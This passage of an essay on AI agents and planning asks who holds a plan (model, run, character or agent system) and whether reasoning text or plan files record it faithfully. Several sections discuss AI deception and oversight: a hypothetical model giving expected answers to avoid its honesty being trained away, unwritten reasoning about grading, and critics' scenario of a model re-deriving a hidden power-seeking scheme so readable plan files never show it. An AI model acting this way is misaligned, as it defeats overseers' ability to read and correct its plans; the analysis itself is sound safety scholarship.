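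William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made the argument precise for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They proved that a transformer of limited numerical precision that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can handle. If a transformer can first write out a number of steps that grows polynomially with the input's length, it can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

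These results concern what networks could compute in principle, so we can't infer from them how long a plan has to be before a particular model needs to write it down. The four-item repair list may well be short enough to prepare within a pass or two, especially if the steps are habitual. The argument also doesn't require the text to be honest or easy to read. The model has to carry the information forward in its choice of tokens, but it could do so in wording that means something else to a human reader.

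The experiment on chains of made-up facts didn't show that models depend more on their written steps when chains are longer, which the argument might suggest. If they did, copying in activity for a different step should redirect the answer more often as the chains get longer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found that from two steps to six, the rate stayed between 75% and 79% for Qwen3-4B and fell from 68% to 30% for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Six look-ups may be too few to reach the limit of either network, and the smaller model completed fewer than half its runs correctly and in the required format.

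Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, test the second step in the argument. Because the dots are always the same, they can't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom, so they add parallel computation but no depth. Pfau and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on artificial problems, such as finding three items in a list that add up to zero, where a network can check many combinations in parallel. The transformers could solve these problems with dots in place of written reasoning, but not when they had to answer immediately. They learned to use the dots only with special training, which fits Lanham and colleagues' finding that dots did not help an ordinary model.

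A model might score twenty possible next actions in parallel and leave no readable trace. It would be harder to work out a twenty-step plan without leaving one if each step depends on the result of the last.

Latent-reasoning models remove this obstacle. Hao and colleagues (2024) trained a model to feed its top-layer activations back in as the next input without turning them into a word, so the chain can grow with every cycle without going through text. They found that these activations could represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a sentence usually states only one. Their model did better than written reasoning on logic problems that required a lot of search, and worse on school mathematics. The case for planning in text therefore depends on tokens being the only way back to the bottom layer.

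### A thought that the text dismisses

Models don't always write down their strategic thoughts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that in training transcripts of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, they observed reasoning about grading that the model had not written down.

A model can also write down a strategic thought without making it clear whether it acted on it. Suppose that during training a model writes that giving the expected answer, instead of the one it believes is right, will keep its honesty from being trained away. It then appears to dismiss this thought, but still gives the expected answer.

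If the text is a complete record, the model considered a strategy, rejected it, and chose the answer that fit the strategy for some other reason. That is possible, because training tends to reward expected answers and the model might have given this one without any strategic thought. But the rejected thought is still in the context when the model answers, and could influence the answer. The model might also represent the same motive internally, with the written thought only a sign of it.

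Deleting the thought and sampling the answer many times would help separate these explanations. If the model gave the expected answer much less often, the written thought was probably contributing to it. If the rate stayed the same, the written thought made little difference, but an unwritten motive could still be influencing the answer. To test for that, researchers would have to find the motive in the activations and suppress it there, as Lindsey and colleagues did with "rabbit".

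### An incomplete log

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) challenges researchers to build a tool for "thought logging", which would list an AI system's goals, beliefs and similar attitudes over time. In his example, a chess program's log contains the goal of winning, then a judgement, held with 80% confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move itself.

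A log of the model's attitudes during the date-parser repair might begin with the goal that the parser reads "03/04/2026" as 3 April, followed by the judgement that a failing test would confirm the fault, and then the goal of writing one. Such a log has the structure of a plan selected for its expected result. Chalmers would like an ideal log to show reasons as well, by linking each attitude to the earlier ones that helped to produce it. We would need those links to tell a chosen list of steps from a habitual one.

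An entry in such a log requires more than finding an active concept because, as Chalmers points out, the same content can be a goal, a belief or a mere supposition, which lead to very different behaviour. The features in the rhyme experiments have this limitation. Hanna and Ameisen note that their planning features seem to represent the planned word in general and are not specific to planning. Researchers have to infer from the features' effects that the model is planning to write "rabbit" and not just associating the word with carrots.

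Reasoning text seems to avoid this problem because it consists of sentences that sometimes explicitly identify something as a goal or state how likely it is. Chalmers writes that it could at best serve as a kind of thought log, but he thinks it would have two serious weaknesses as one: it often misdescribes the process behind the answer, and it probably leaves out important attitudes.

Later experiments support the point about omissions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's copied sentence contained none of the arithmetic. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked for internal concepts that five small open models used both when answering directly and when answering after reasoning. Removing these shared concepts lowered the probability of the answer, but in a case study the reasoning text didn't always mention the important ones.

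No log could list all of a model's attitudes. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from dispositional ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, the dispositional attitudes would be in the weights, and there may be infinitely many of them. Throughout the date-parser repair, the model might rely on the belief that a test failing before a patch and passing after it is evidence that the patch works, without ever writing this down.

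## Which thing has the plan: the model, one run, the character or the whole system

A log of goals and beliefs has to be about a particular thing. In the date-parser repair, that thing could be the model, one of its runs, the character it plays, the agent system, or that system together with its user.

### Five candidates

The model is the simplest candidate. Both runs used the same weights, so clearing the context leaves the model unchanged, but switching to a different model removes this candidate. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review a philosophical debate about which entity, if any, has the mental states that people attribute to language models. They report that Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, rejects the model for three reasons: it is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation,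 and it behaves too differently in different contexts for any one set of beliefs and desires to fit. The last reason is a serious one for plans, because the weights used to repair this parser may also be in use at the same time for thousands of other users, some with opposite aims. The four-step plan is also never stored in the weights.

Attributing the plan to the hardware doesn't settle whose plan it is, because data centres may split one conversation between servers in different states, and a single chip can process several conversations at once.

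A run is close to what these philosophers call a virtual instance, which is the model working on one conversation, whatever hardware it uses. It ends when someone clears the context. Beckmann and Butlin argue that it also ends if a different model takes over partway. As a model processes a text, it stores lists of numbers for each token and uses them to process later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. If the same model continues on another server, it can recompute almost exactly the same numbers from the transcript, but a different model would compute different ones. If another model had taken over the carrot couplet after "His hunger", it would have received those words without the preparation for "rabbit", and might have ended the line with "habit".

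Chalmers would count both models as parts of one thread, a series of runs in which each takes over the conversation from the last. The date-parser repair is not clearly one thread, because the second run took over only a short file, not the conversation. The philosopher Jonathan Birch holds that even successive steps within a conversation have too little in common to belong to one lasting subject, since they share only the transcript and the weights. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the steps also share the stored numbers. But clearing the context deletes those numbers, so the two runs in the repair share only a little text and the weights.

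The character is the assistant the user seems to be talking to. Language models can write in the voice of many characters, and companies train them to favour a helpful assistant. According to *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026), a character has a mind if people can predict it accurately and efficiently by attributing psychological states to it, and the model is only what simulates it. Such a character could survive a change of model and, by the same reasoning, a cleared context, as long as the later text shows the same psychological pattern.

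Beckmann and Butlin tie characters to patterns of activity inside the network, which gives two narrower candidates. One is the part of a run in which a given character is active, which ends when the run does. The other is the set of mechanisms in a model that produce the character wherever it appears. These mechanisms survive a cleared context but not a change of model. Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had come to call itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten. They left the text alone and shifted the stored activity for the model's own earlier replies by about 15% towards its usual assistant character. The model then called itself a language model ten times out of ten. A character therefore lasts through a run partly because of stored activity that clearing the context would delete. The second run in the repair had to start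 the assistant afresh from its training and instructions.

When the scaffold clears the context, the agent system keeps the progress file but loses any reasoning the model hadn't saved. If the developer also replaces the model, the scaffold and files remain, much as a firm keeps a project plan when the engineer in charge leaves.

The last candidate includes the user as well as the agent system. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) use the word "midtended" for a kind of agency that arises when a person and a language model work closely together. They consider it closer to producing an intention than to using a tool. If the context and the file were both lost, the user and the agent system together could still have the goal of making the parser read "03/04/2026" as 3 April. But in the repair, the user supplied only the goal. The case for joint planning would be stronger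 if the user had reordered the list.

| Candidate | When the context is cleared | When the model is replaced | In the date-parser repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Loses nothing, but never stored the plan | Ends | Wrote and followed the plan, while also doing other users' work |
| One run | Ends | Ends, according to Beckmann and Butlin | The first run wrote the plan and the second took it over |
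| Character | Survives, unless it is tied to one run | Survives only if a matching pattern in new text is enough | One assistant throughout, or two very similar ones |
| Agent system | Keeps the files | Keeps the files and the scaffold | Had the remaining steps throughout |
| System and user | Also keeps what the user remembers | Also keeps what the user remembers | Had the goal before there was a plan |

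### Following a plan that another run wrote

The second run didn't write the plan it followed, but it could still have adopted it, as an employee adopts a manager's plan. If the second run read the code, saw why the test failed and concluded that the patch would help, it had its own reason to follow the plan. If it carried out the next item only because its instructions were to continue from the file, it was more like Shakey's execution program, and only the first run could have selected the plan.

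This difference matters less for the agent system, because the same system chose the steps and later carried them out, even if no part of it could still give the reason for choosing them. People often use a week-old shopping list without remembering why they put each item on it. The agent system also contained the plan between the runs, when the model was producing no text for this job.

Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and pictures to keep track of what he is doing. The comparison fits the second run well, but it doesn't establish whether the model or the agent system has the plan. Leonard's brain corresponds to the weights and his notes to the files, and it is disputed whether such notes are part of an agent or only a tool.

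### Sentences in the role of beliefs and plans

The best-known case for attributing the plan to the whole agent system comes from Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They define a language agent as a language model together with one or more files of sentences that play the roles of its beliefs, desires, plans and observations. They compare the model to the cerebral cortex because it does most of the processing. The program gives each sentence its role by specifying how the model processes it when deciding what the agent does. If the program supplies a sentence to the model as a fact whenever the agent has to choose, the sentence works like a belief, and if the program supplies it as a goal, it works like a desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are sympathetic to the idea that such agents really have beliefs and desires, but their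 argument requires only that the agents behave as though they do.

Their main example is the simulated town of Smallville, which Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) describe in *Generative Agents*. Each resident begins as a short text about a person's occupation, relationships and goals. A program then repeatedly calls a language model, in this case gpt-3.5-turbo:

1. The program records what the resident observes, in sentences, in a file called the memory stream.
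2. The model scores each memory for importance and picks out the ones that are relevant to the current situation.
3. When the scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happens two or three times a day, the model asks itself questions about them and draws general conclusions. The program stores these "reflections" with pointers to the memories behind them, and later reflections can build on earlier ones.
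4. Each day the model writes a plan based on the resident's goals and memories. The plan goes into the memory stream too, and the model can revise it during the day.

One resident, Klaus Mueller, meets Wolfgang only in passing but has seen Maria working hard on research in another field. From such observations, the model produced the reflection that Klaus and Maria share an interest. Another resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election. He spent the day asking people to vote for him, and by evening the whole town was talking about his chances.

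Sam's plan is hard to attribute to the model, because the same model also wrote the plans of the people Sam was trying to persuade. It is equally hard to attribute to one run, since separate calls scored the memories, drew the conclusions and wrote the plan. The text in their files and the way the program uses it distinguish Sam from Klaus. Sam's character also depends on those files, because the program has to give them to the model again each time Sam acts.

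Coding agents resemble Smallville less closely. A scaffold that reads a plan and dispatches its steps gives the plan its role, but the scaffolds of Claude Code and Codex only store the task list. So whether an item on the list works as an intention or only as a record depends largely on what the model does with it, and therefore on how the model was trained.

### Text that means the opposite of what it says

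An early reader objected that English words in a file need not have their usual meanings. Suppose someone modifies BabyAGI, one of the first language agents, to store the opposite of every task it receives and reverse each task again when reading it. The agent would work as before, but anyone who read the file as ordinary English would expect the opposite of what the agent was going to do.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accepted the example. They replied that "Do not write a poem about existential risk" is a plan to write the poem in such an agent, because the program turns every stored task into its negation. Their claim had been that a person who knows how a particular agent works can find a rule for translating its files, and that rule need not give stored sentences their usual meanings.

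This is a good reply if the reversal is in the program, where a programmer can find it by reading a few lines of code. It is much less reassuring if the reversal is in the weights. A model might learn in training to use "check the logs" to mean something else, and no one could find that rule in the scaffold. People could infer it only from what the agent did after writing the phrase.

### Would legible plans make AI safer?

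Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that language agents should lower the probability of losing control of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) by about a factor of ten. They start from four probabilities in Carlsmith's 2021 report, each conditional on AGI and on the earlier claims in the list:

- Safe systems are much harder to build than comparable unsafe ones (0.4).
- Some systems encounter inputs that lead them to seek power (0.65).
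- This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity (0.4).
- The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (0.95).

Multiplying these gives about 0.1, or 10%. They expect language agents to lower the first and third probabilities "very substantially" and the second "moderately", and they work out two versions:

- If "very substantially" means tenfold and "moderately" means by half, the result is 0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0005, or 0.05%.
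- If the terms mean by half and by a quarter, it is 0.2 × 0.49 × 0.2 × 0.95 ≈ 0.019, or 1.9%.

The first version lowers the risk about 200-fold and the second about fivefold, so the factor of ten is a judgement that falls between them. The calculations mainly show how much the answer depends on what "very substantially" means.

The reduction in the third probability depends on plans that people can read. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that because language agents store their beliefs, desires and plans in ordinary language, people could detect agents that plan to seek power and disable them, perhaps with the help of weaker AI systems that read the files. This works only if the stored plan means what its readers take it to mean, it is the plan that guides the agent, there is no other important plan elsewhere in the system, and someone reads the file and steps in before the agent acts. The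 architecture may ensure the first two conditions in some agents, but it can't ensure the last two.

They considered whether the model could have a second plan. A future model, which they call GPT-10, might have its own goals and write a plan for a Valentine's Day party that secretly served those goals. They thought this unlikely because nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent, so it has no reason to mislead and doesn't know which answers would steer the agent. Since its weights don't change during operation, it would also have to write any long-term scheme in the agent's memory, where people could read it. As further protection, they suggested having GPT-4 grade each plan for danger, or letting the agent act only if ten copies of the model recommended the same plan.

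Critics answered that a capable model could work out its situation from the prompt. If the prompt lists three failed attempts at a problem, and they are the three ideas the model would have tried first, the model can guess that it is running in a loop. It would not have to store its scheme either. If the model tends to arrive at the same scheme in similar situations, each run can work it out again, and the agent system's files will never contain it. The planner would then be the model or its separate runs, and a person who edited the progress file would not be editing the plan.

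In another objection, a critic named Yum argued that making AI systems easier to align also makes them more useful to people who want to do harm. Kirk-Giannini replied that the paper's central claim covered only catastrophes in which humans lose control of an AGI.

### Language agents since 2023

Current coding agents still fit much of the 2023 description. Users state goals in ordinary language, the weights don't change during a job, and anyone with access can read a progress file. But today's models don't have to guess that they are running an agent, because their context describes their tools. OpenAI's Codex models were also reportedly trained with the harness.

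Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini recommended language agents as an alternative to agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns whatever behaviour earns reward. Developers have since combined the two by using reinforcement learning to train language models to reason and use tools, then putting those models in scaffolds with files. A goal written in plain English doesn't remove what the model has learned from reward. The 2023 paper contains an example of such a problem. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model, to give helpful answers to harmless questions, and it later explained how to steal without getting caught.

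Agents may also now do less of their planning in files. Barandiaran and Almendros note that planning and self-evaluation, which developers used to add with special prompts, are now often built into reasoning models. The newest coding agents have no task list by default, and users see at most a summary of the agents' reasoning. The 2023 account therefore fits fairly well when an agent works from a detailed progress file, but poorly when it tracks its steps in hidden reasoning or activations. The safety argument is also weaker when the tracking is hidden, because the people who are supposed to read the plan can't see it.

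In later, less hopeful work with Cappelen and Hawthorne, Goldstein challenges the idea that humanity will survive powerful AI by aligning it with human values. One of their objections is that AI systems will form conflicting goals of their own.

### Planners made of parts that don't plan

Carlsmith allows that a system can plan even if none of its parts do. Suppose that one model proposes ways to repair the parser, a second estimates how likely each is to work, and a short program picks the repair rated most likely to work and passes it to a third model, which edits the code. No single part makes a plan and executes it in pursuit of an objective, but the combination does. Testing each part separately could therefore miss the system's agentic planning.

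In a later essay, Carlsmith writes that building agents from more modular parts might make them safer, but that his discussion of power-seeking would still apply "to the agent as a whole". This does not show that every agent system is itself a planner. In the date-parser repair, one run reasoned about the fault, chose the steps and carried out the first two, so that run may meet his definition even without the file. The case for treating the whole system as the planner is stronger when no single run does enough to meet the definition.

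He does not count an agent as an AI agent if significant parts of it are human. His argument would therefore exclude close partnerships between a user and a system, but a user who only asks for a repair is hardly a significant part of the agent that performs it.

Carlsmith also needs to say when two AIs count as the same one, because an AI that seeks power on its own poses different problems from several that cooperate. He used to treat copies and successors of a model as a single agent if they shared a causal history and worked towards the same outcomes in the world. By that rule, an altruist's clones would count as the same agent, but a selfish person's would not. He now leans towards a simpler rule, under which each copy of a set of weights is a separate AI. He admits this is awkward, since a single conversation with Claude may involve several copies.

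If different copies of the weights served the two runs of the repair, the simpler rule awkwardly counts them as two AIs and the progress file as a message from one to the other. The older rule probably counts them as one agent, because they share a history and a goal. Carlsmith thinks the exact rule matters less than how easily the AIs can coordinate and how likely they are to share goals. A progress file makes coordination easy under either rule, so people who want to prevent coordination would have reason to monitor the file.

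### Agency in the model, or in neither

Goldstein and Levinstein look for beliefs, desires and intentions in the language model itself, both in its internal representations and in its dispositions to act, though they don't consider the evidence decisive. If a model can have its own intentions, the progress file might be only a reminder of one. The rhyme experiments described earlier give some support to the idea that it can, since no file contained the plan to write "rabbit". But that plan consisted of activity during one run, so it supports treating the run as the planner at least as much as it supports treating the weights as the planner.

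Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are autonomous agents. They hold that an autonomous agent has to produce and maintain itself as a distinct individual, derive its norms from this self-maintenance, and regulate its interactions with its surroundings by those norms. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It makes its own membrane and chemistry, sugar is good for it because it needs sugar to survive, and it adjusts its movement to reach it. A language model doesn't maintain itself or generate its own goals, and it acts only when prompted.

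Adding a scaffold and files would change little. The loop lets the coding agent take many steps from one request, but the system doesn't build or repair itself, and a working date parser benefits the user rather than the agent. Under these conditions, neither the model nor the agent system counts as an autonomous agent.

A system that depends on others for its parts and goals could still have a plan. Shakey depended on engineers for both, but its planner, STRIPS, produced one of the clearest examples of an explicit plan. Barandiaran and Almendros grant that theories that define the mind by its processing of representations can comfortably count language models as agents. Their own conditions for agency are most relevant to whether anything involved in the repair has aims of its own, and perhaps only the user does.

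### When several interpretations fit

Many of these views identify a planner by looking for the thing whose behaviour makes most sense in terms of beliefs and desires. The conference abstract *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* raises a difficulty for this method that goes back to the philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson. Several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may fit everything an agent does equally well, even if we assume the agent is rational. If so, the list of goals and beliefs produced by a thought-logging tool would depend partly on its designer's choices and would not be the only correct one.

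In the date-parser repair, the second run might want the parser to read dates correctly and believe that the patch will achieve this. It might want all the tests to pass, whether or not the dates come out right. Or it might want to complete whatever steps it finds in the progress file. Any of these aims would lead it to patch the code and run the tests. The written plan narrows the possibilities because it sets out the steps, but it doesn't show why the run takes them.

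More evidence could resolve some of this uncertainty. If the file contained a step that would make the tests pass while leaving the dates wrong, the three interpretations would predict different behaviour. A deeper worry is that rival interpretations might remain after every possible experiment. According to the abstract, philosophers would then have to give up this way of assigning attitudes or find stricter constraints on it. One possible constraint is to require internal representations that function as the attributed beliefs and goals, as Beckmann and Butlin do when they look for persistent features inside the network.

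The same difficulty affects the choice of planner. We would expect the same patch whether we describe the system as carrying out its own plan or the second run as carrying out the first run's plan. Beckmann and Butlin report a proposal by Jones and colleagues that people can count language models at different levels in different contexts. A user who wants to know whether the repair will continue tomorrow can treat the agent system as the planner, since the file will still be there. A developer about to move the same weights to a different scaffold needs to know what the model would do without the file.

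## Whether a plan file is part of the agent or a tool it uses

Treating the agent system as the planner in the date-parser repair assumes that the progress file is part of the planner. But the file could be a tool, like a map that a driver keeps in the car. Philosophers have debated the same question about people and their notebooks since the 1990s.

### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Players take about a second to rotate a shape in their imagination but only about 0.3 seconds to rotate it on the screen with a button, and they often press the button just to find out whether the shape will fit. If an implant did the same rotation inside a player's head, we would probably call it part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently.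 Their general rule, known as the parity principle, is that something in the world is part of the cognitive process if it works as a process we would readily call cognitive had it happened in the head.

They then apply the idea to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries, so he looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also had the belief before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. They reject the alternative that Otto believes only that the notebook contains the address, because we would then have to mention the notebook in explaining almost everything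 he does, which they consider "one step too many".

Four features make Otto's case convincing:

1. *Constant availability.* Otto always has the notebook and rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. *Easy access.* He can get the information without difficulty.
3. *Automatic endorsement.* He accepts what he reads without checking it.
4. *Past endorsement.* He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

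Clark and Chalmers are unsure about the fourth, because people may pick up ordinary beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

The argument in "The Extended Mind" is about beliefs, but a plan file mainly contains intentions. Endorsing an address in a notebook means taking it to be true, whereas endorsing a planned step means treating it as settled, which is close to Bratman's idea of commitment. The paper's fourth condition is that the person consciously endorsed the information in the past. It is unclear whether a language model does anything consciously, so for agents the condition can require only that the agent accepted the step when the text was written.

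### Three kinds of text, four conditions

Reasoning text, task lists and memory files come out differently.

| Condition | Reasoning text | Task list | Memory file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant availability | Yes, while it stays in the context | Only if the agent keeps a list and goes back to it | Usually at the start of a run, perhaps not later |
| Easy access | Yes, with no look-up | Yes, in the context or one tool call away | Yes, if the agent can find the right file |
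| Automatic endorsement | Often, but less when the model firmly prefers another action | Doubtful, since agents drop many planned steps | Unknown |
| Past endorsement | Only for some of the text | Yes, if the model entered the item | Depends on who wrote it and who counts as the agent |

Reasoning text does best on the first two conditions, because the model doesn't have to look up text that is already in its context. It does worst on the fourth, because it can include options the model rejects. In the date-parser repair, for example, the model might write "I could patch the slash branch now" just before deciding against it. Similarly, if Otto's notebook contained every address he had ever considered, we couldn't tell from it which ones he believed were right.

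A task list is closer to a record of what the agent has accepted, since the model has to call a tool to add an item. But Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found, for task lists and prose plans taken together, that agents often abandon steps they have written down.

Whether a memory file meets the fourth condition depends on whose plan it is supposed to be. The first run of the repair accepted the two remaining steps when it saved them, and so did the agent system, but the second run had never seen them. Suppose an intruder adds a step to the file between the runs. If the fourth condition is required, the new step isn't part of the agent's plan until a run adopts it, but otherwise it could be part of the plan immediately. Clark and Chalmers raise the same problem about a notebook that has been tampered with and leave it open.

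If engineers made an agent check every entry in its progress file against the code, the agent would be harder to mislead, but under the third condition the file would be less clearly part of the agent.

### The coupling objection

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark and others of a coupling-constitution fallacy, which is to infer that one thing is part of another because the two interact closely. They open with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 "because it was coupled to the mathematician." Nerve cells make muscles contract, but they aren't part of the muscles. By the same reasoning, an agent could read and update its progress file at every step without the file becoming part of the agent.

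Adams and Aizawa think that whether something is part of a cognitive process depends on its own nature. They propose that cognition consists of certain kinds of causal process involving content that doesn't come from convention. A stop sign means "stop" because people have agreed that it does, but a thought about a tree needs no such agreement. The words in Otto's notebook and in a progress file also get their meanings from convention. Adams and Aizawa accept that minds could extend into the world but deny that human minds do, because the evidence suggests that brains process information differently from notebooks, DVD players and other tools.

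That evidence doesn't settle the matter for language models, because once the scaffold has put a progress file into the context, the network processes the file's words the same way it processes words the model has just written. The sharper difference is between text in the context and text on a disk, which the network doesn't process.

Clark responded in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that a single neuron in a monkey's visual system doesn't think either, yet it is part of a monkey that does. Coupling is supposed to make the notebook part of a thinking system without making the notebook itself think. Clark addresses conventional meaning by imagining Martians who can store images of pages they have seen and read them later. We would count the stored images as part of a Martian's memory even before the Martian read them, although the words on the pages are conventional. Clark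 adds that when Otto uses the notebook, the whole process includes his brain, which can supply whatever non-conventional content cognition needs.

Zed Adams (not the Fred Adams who wrote with Aizawa) and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, take a position in between. They agree with Clark that the main argument for the extended mind commits no fallacy, but they think tight coupling is not enough and that the system as a whole must also take responsibility for its meaningful activity. A coding agent might come closer to meeting this requirement if it noticed that its progress file contradicted the bug report and corrected the file. The requirement is in tension with automatic endorsement, since an agent that never questions the file would never correct it.

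### Aids that stay outside

The philosopher Robert Rupert defends a less radical view, called embedded cognition, in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004). It holds that thinking depends heavily on things outside the thinker, but that these things aren't part of the thinker's mind. Someone who wants to talk to the only other person in a room doesn't need a detailed mental picture of the room, because a quick look for signs of life is enough to find them. The room makes the task easier without being part of anyone's mind. Historians can't fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy in the 1920s, but the economy wasn't part of the invasion.

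Rupert argues that the extended view faces a dilemma over whether to require past endorsement. Without that requirement, almost everyone with a telephone would count as believing every number in the directory, because the operator is always available, easy to reach and trusted. Requiring past endorsement avoids this result but gives a special role to conscious acceptance inside the person, and it then seems more natural to say that the person uses the notebook.

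A coding agent connected to a company's Jira tracker raises the same problem. If the agent can open any ticket and trusts what it finds, every plan in the tracker might count as its own under the first three conditions. We could count only the plans it has accepted, but it accepts plans during a run, which makes the tracker look more like a source it consults than part of the agent.

Rupert also argues that external records work too differently from human memory to be the same kind of thing. Nobody could hold a normal conversation by writing down each remark and searching through the pages before replying. He thinks we should keep the embedded view, which is more conservative, unless the extended view explains more.

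Zhou and colleagues are similarly cautious about agents. They borrow from Clark and Chalmers the idea that the boundary between agent and environment is a design choice that affects performance, without claiming that files are literally part of a mind. They also draw on Donald Norman's work on cognitive artifacts. A shopping list changes the shopper's task rather than enlarging their memory, since recognising an item on the list is easier than recalling it. The progress file changes the second run's task in much the same way, because the run can read where the fault is instead of finding it again.

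The extended and embedded views predict the same patch but differ on whether the agent has a plan between runs. On the extended view, the agent still plans to patch the parser during that time, so someone who edits the file changes the agent's plan directly. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be morally equivalent to interfering with the person. On the embedded view, the file between runs is only a text that would lead a suitable reader to form a plan. The second run gets its plan by reading the file, so someone who edits the file gives that run a misleading instruction.

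### A language model with a library

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, gave a language model an external memory and asked whether the result was an extended artificial intelligence. They called it Digital Andy because its memory contained 58 of Andy Clark's publications, nearly a million words. They split the text into passages and stored each one with a list of numbers representing its meaning. When a user asks a question, an app converts it into numbers in the same way, finds the closest passages (either 20 paragraphs or 5 longer sections), and sends them with the question to the model, gpt-3.5-turbo.

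Smart and colleagues considered two differences from Otto. The first is that the external memory might be redundant. With its default instructions and no retrieved passages, the model answered "Who is Otto?" by discussing the Germanic origins of the name. But when told to impersonate Clark, it identified the right Otto without any passages, so it must have learned some of Clark's work in training. Smart and colleagues don't think this rules out an extended system, as long as the model uses the passages. Someone who could multiply 777 by 999 in their head may still do it on paper, and on the extended view the paper is part of the process. The same goes for a model whose habits already match its plan file, provided it uses the file.

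The second difference, which Smart and colleagues call the agency problem, led them to conclude that Digital Andy was not an extended artificial intelligence. Otto opens his notebook because he wants to go to the museum, whereas Digital Andy's model never requests information. The app starts the search, chooses the passages and puts them into the context. It also receives the user's question, calls the model and displays the answer, so we could just as easily describe the model as part of the app's extended process. According to a note in the paper, the authors disagreed about how much the agency problem matters, and the view expressed is the lead author's.

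They think newer systems, in which the model can start searches and call tools by itself, avoid the problem. A coding agent with a memory tool seems to be one of these systems. In the second run of the date-parser repair, the model requests the progress file and the scaffold fetches it, much as Otto might ask an assistant to read him an entry. Smart and colleagues allow that Otto's mind might still be extended if the assistant were responding to his request.

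The escape is only partial, though. The model doesn't choose to take the first look by itself, because Anthropic's standard instruction is to check the memory directory first. The scaffold still calls the model for every pass, as Digital Andy's app did. And if the scaffold put the progress file into the new context automatically, the second run would be in almost the same position as Digital Andy's model, even if it wrote an identical patch. It seems odd that such a small change in the software would determine whether the file is part of the agent.

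If the agent is the whole agent system, the agency problem disappears, because the program that fetches the file is also part of the agent. But then the file doesn't extend the agent, since it was part of the agent from the start.

### Speed as a test

*Memory in the Loop* (Khan and Lipizzi, 2026) proposes an engineering version of the conditions. A memory store is eligible to be part of an agent's working memory if reading and writing take little time compared with a language model's reasoning step, which lasts about a second. It becomes part of working memory when the agent's loop is built to consult it. A store in the same process as the agent's program responds in about 100 microseconds, while a typical cloud database takes about 110 milliseconds. Searching by meaning also requires an embedder, a model that converts text into numbers, and calling one over a network adds 200 to 400 milliseconds.

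They calculate how many look-ups an agent can afford in each step:

look-ups per step = β/(1 − β) × r/c

Here β is the largest share of total time that memory may take, r is the time spent reasoning in each step, and c is the time per look-up. The table gives their results for a one-second step in which memory may take up to 10% of the time.

| Arrangement | Time per look-up | Look-ups per step |
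|---|---|---|
| Store in the same process, local embedder | 0.12 ms | 953 |
| Store in the same process, network embedder | 202 ms | 0.55 |
| Cloud store, network embedder | 312 ms | 0.36 |

An agent with either of the slower arrangements doesn't have time for a look-up at every step, so it has to ration them. Khan and Lipizzi tested the effect by giving agents a fixed time budget for memory and varying only the delay. Agents with the fastest store repeated none of 12 actions unnecessarily, while those with a delay of 110 milliseconds repeated 7.2 on average. But the budget at that delay was too small for any look-ups, so the result mainly shows how agents perform without their memory, and it doesn't show that a slow memory belongs to the agent any less than a fast one.

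Speed is not sufficient, as Khan and Lipizzi accept. In another of their experiments, agents saved up to 17 items in a very fast store but read from it only once per run. Their best example of a store that meets the conditions is a guard against repeated actions, in which the scaffold checks the store before every action and the loop acts on the result. But a program that consults the memory on the model's behalf is what counted against Digital Andy. The guard could make the store part of the agent system's memory but, by Smart and colleagues' reasoning, not part of the model's.

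A stored plan doesn't seem to need fast access either. Clark and Chalmers describe Inga's friend Lucy, whose biological memory is only slowly connected to the rest of her mind. She still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street, as long as she can get at the information. Khan and Lipizzi can agree, because they class Otto's notebook as long-term memory, not working memory. A progress file is similar. The second run can read it once and keep the text in its context, so a half-second wait would hardly matter in a long repair. Speed matters more for something the agent has to check at every step, such as a record of the actions it has already tried.

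Because the test compares the store's speed with that of a reasoning step, switching to a much faster model could make a store ineligible even if the store and the agent's use of it stayed the same. Khan and Lipizzi accept that eligibility depends on how fast the agent thinks. That dependence is reasonable in a test of how often an agent can consult its memory without much delay, but strange in a test of which things are parts of the agent.

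### Was there a mind before the notebook?

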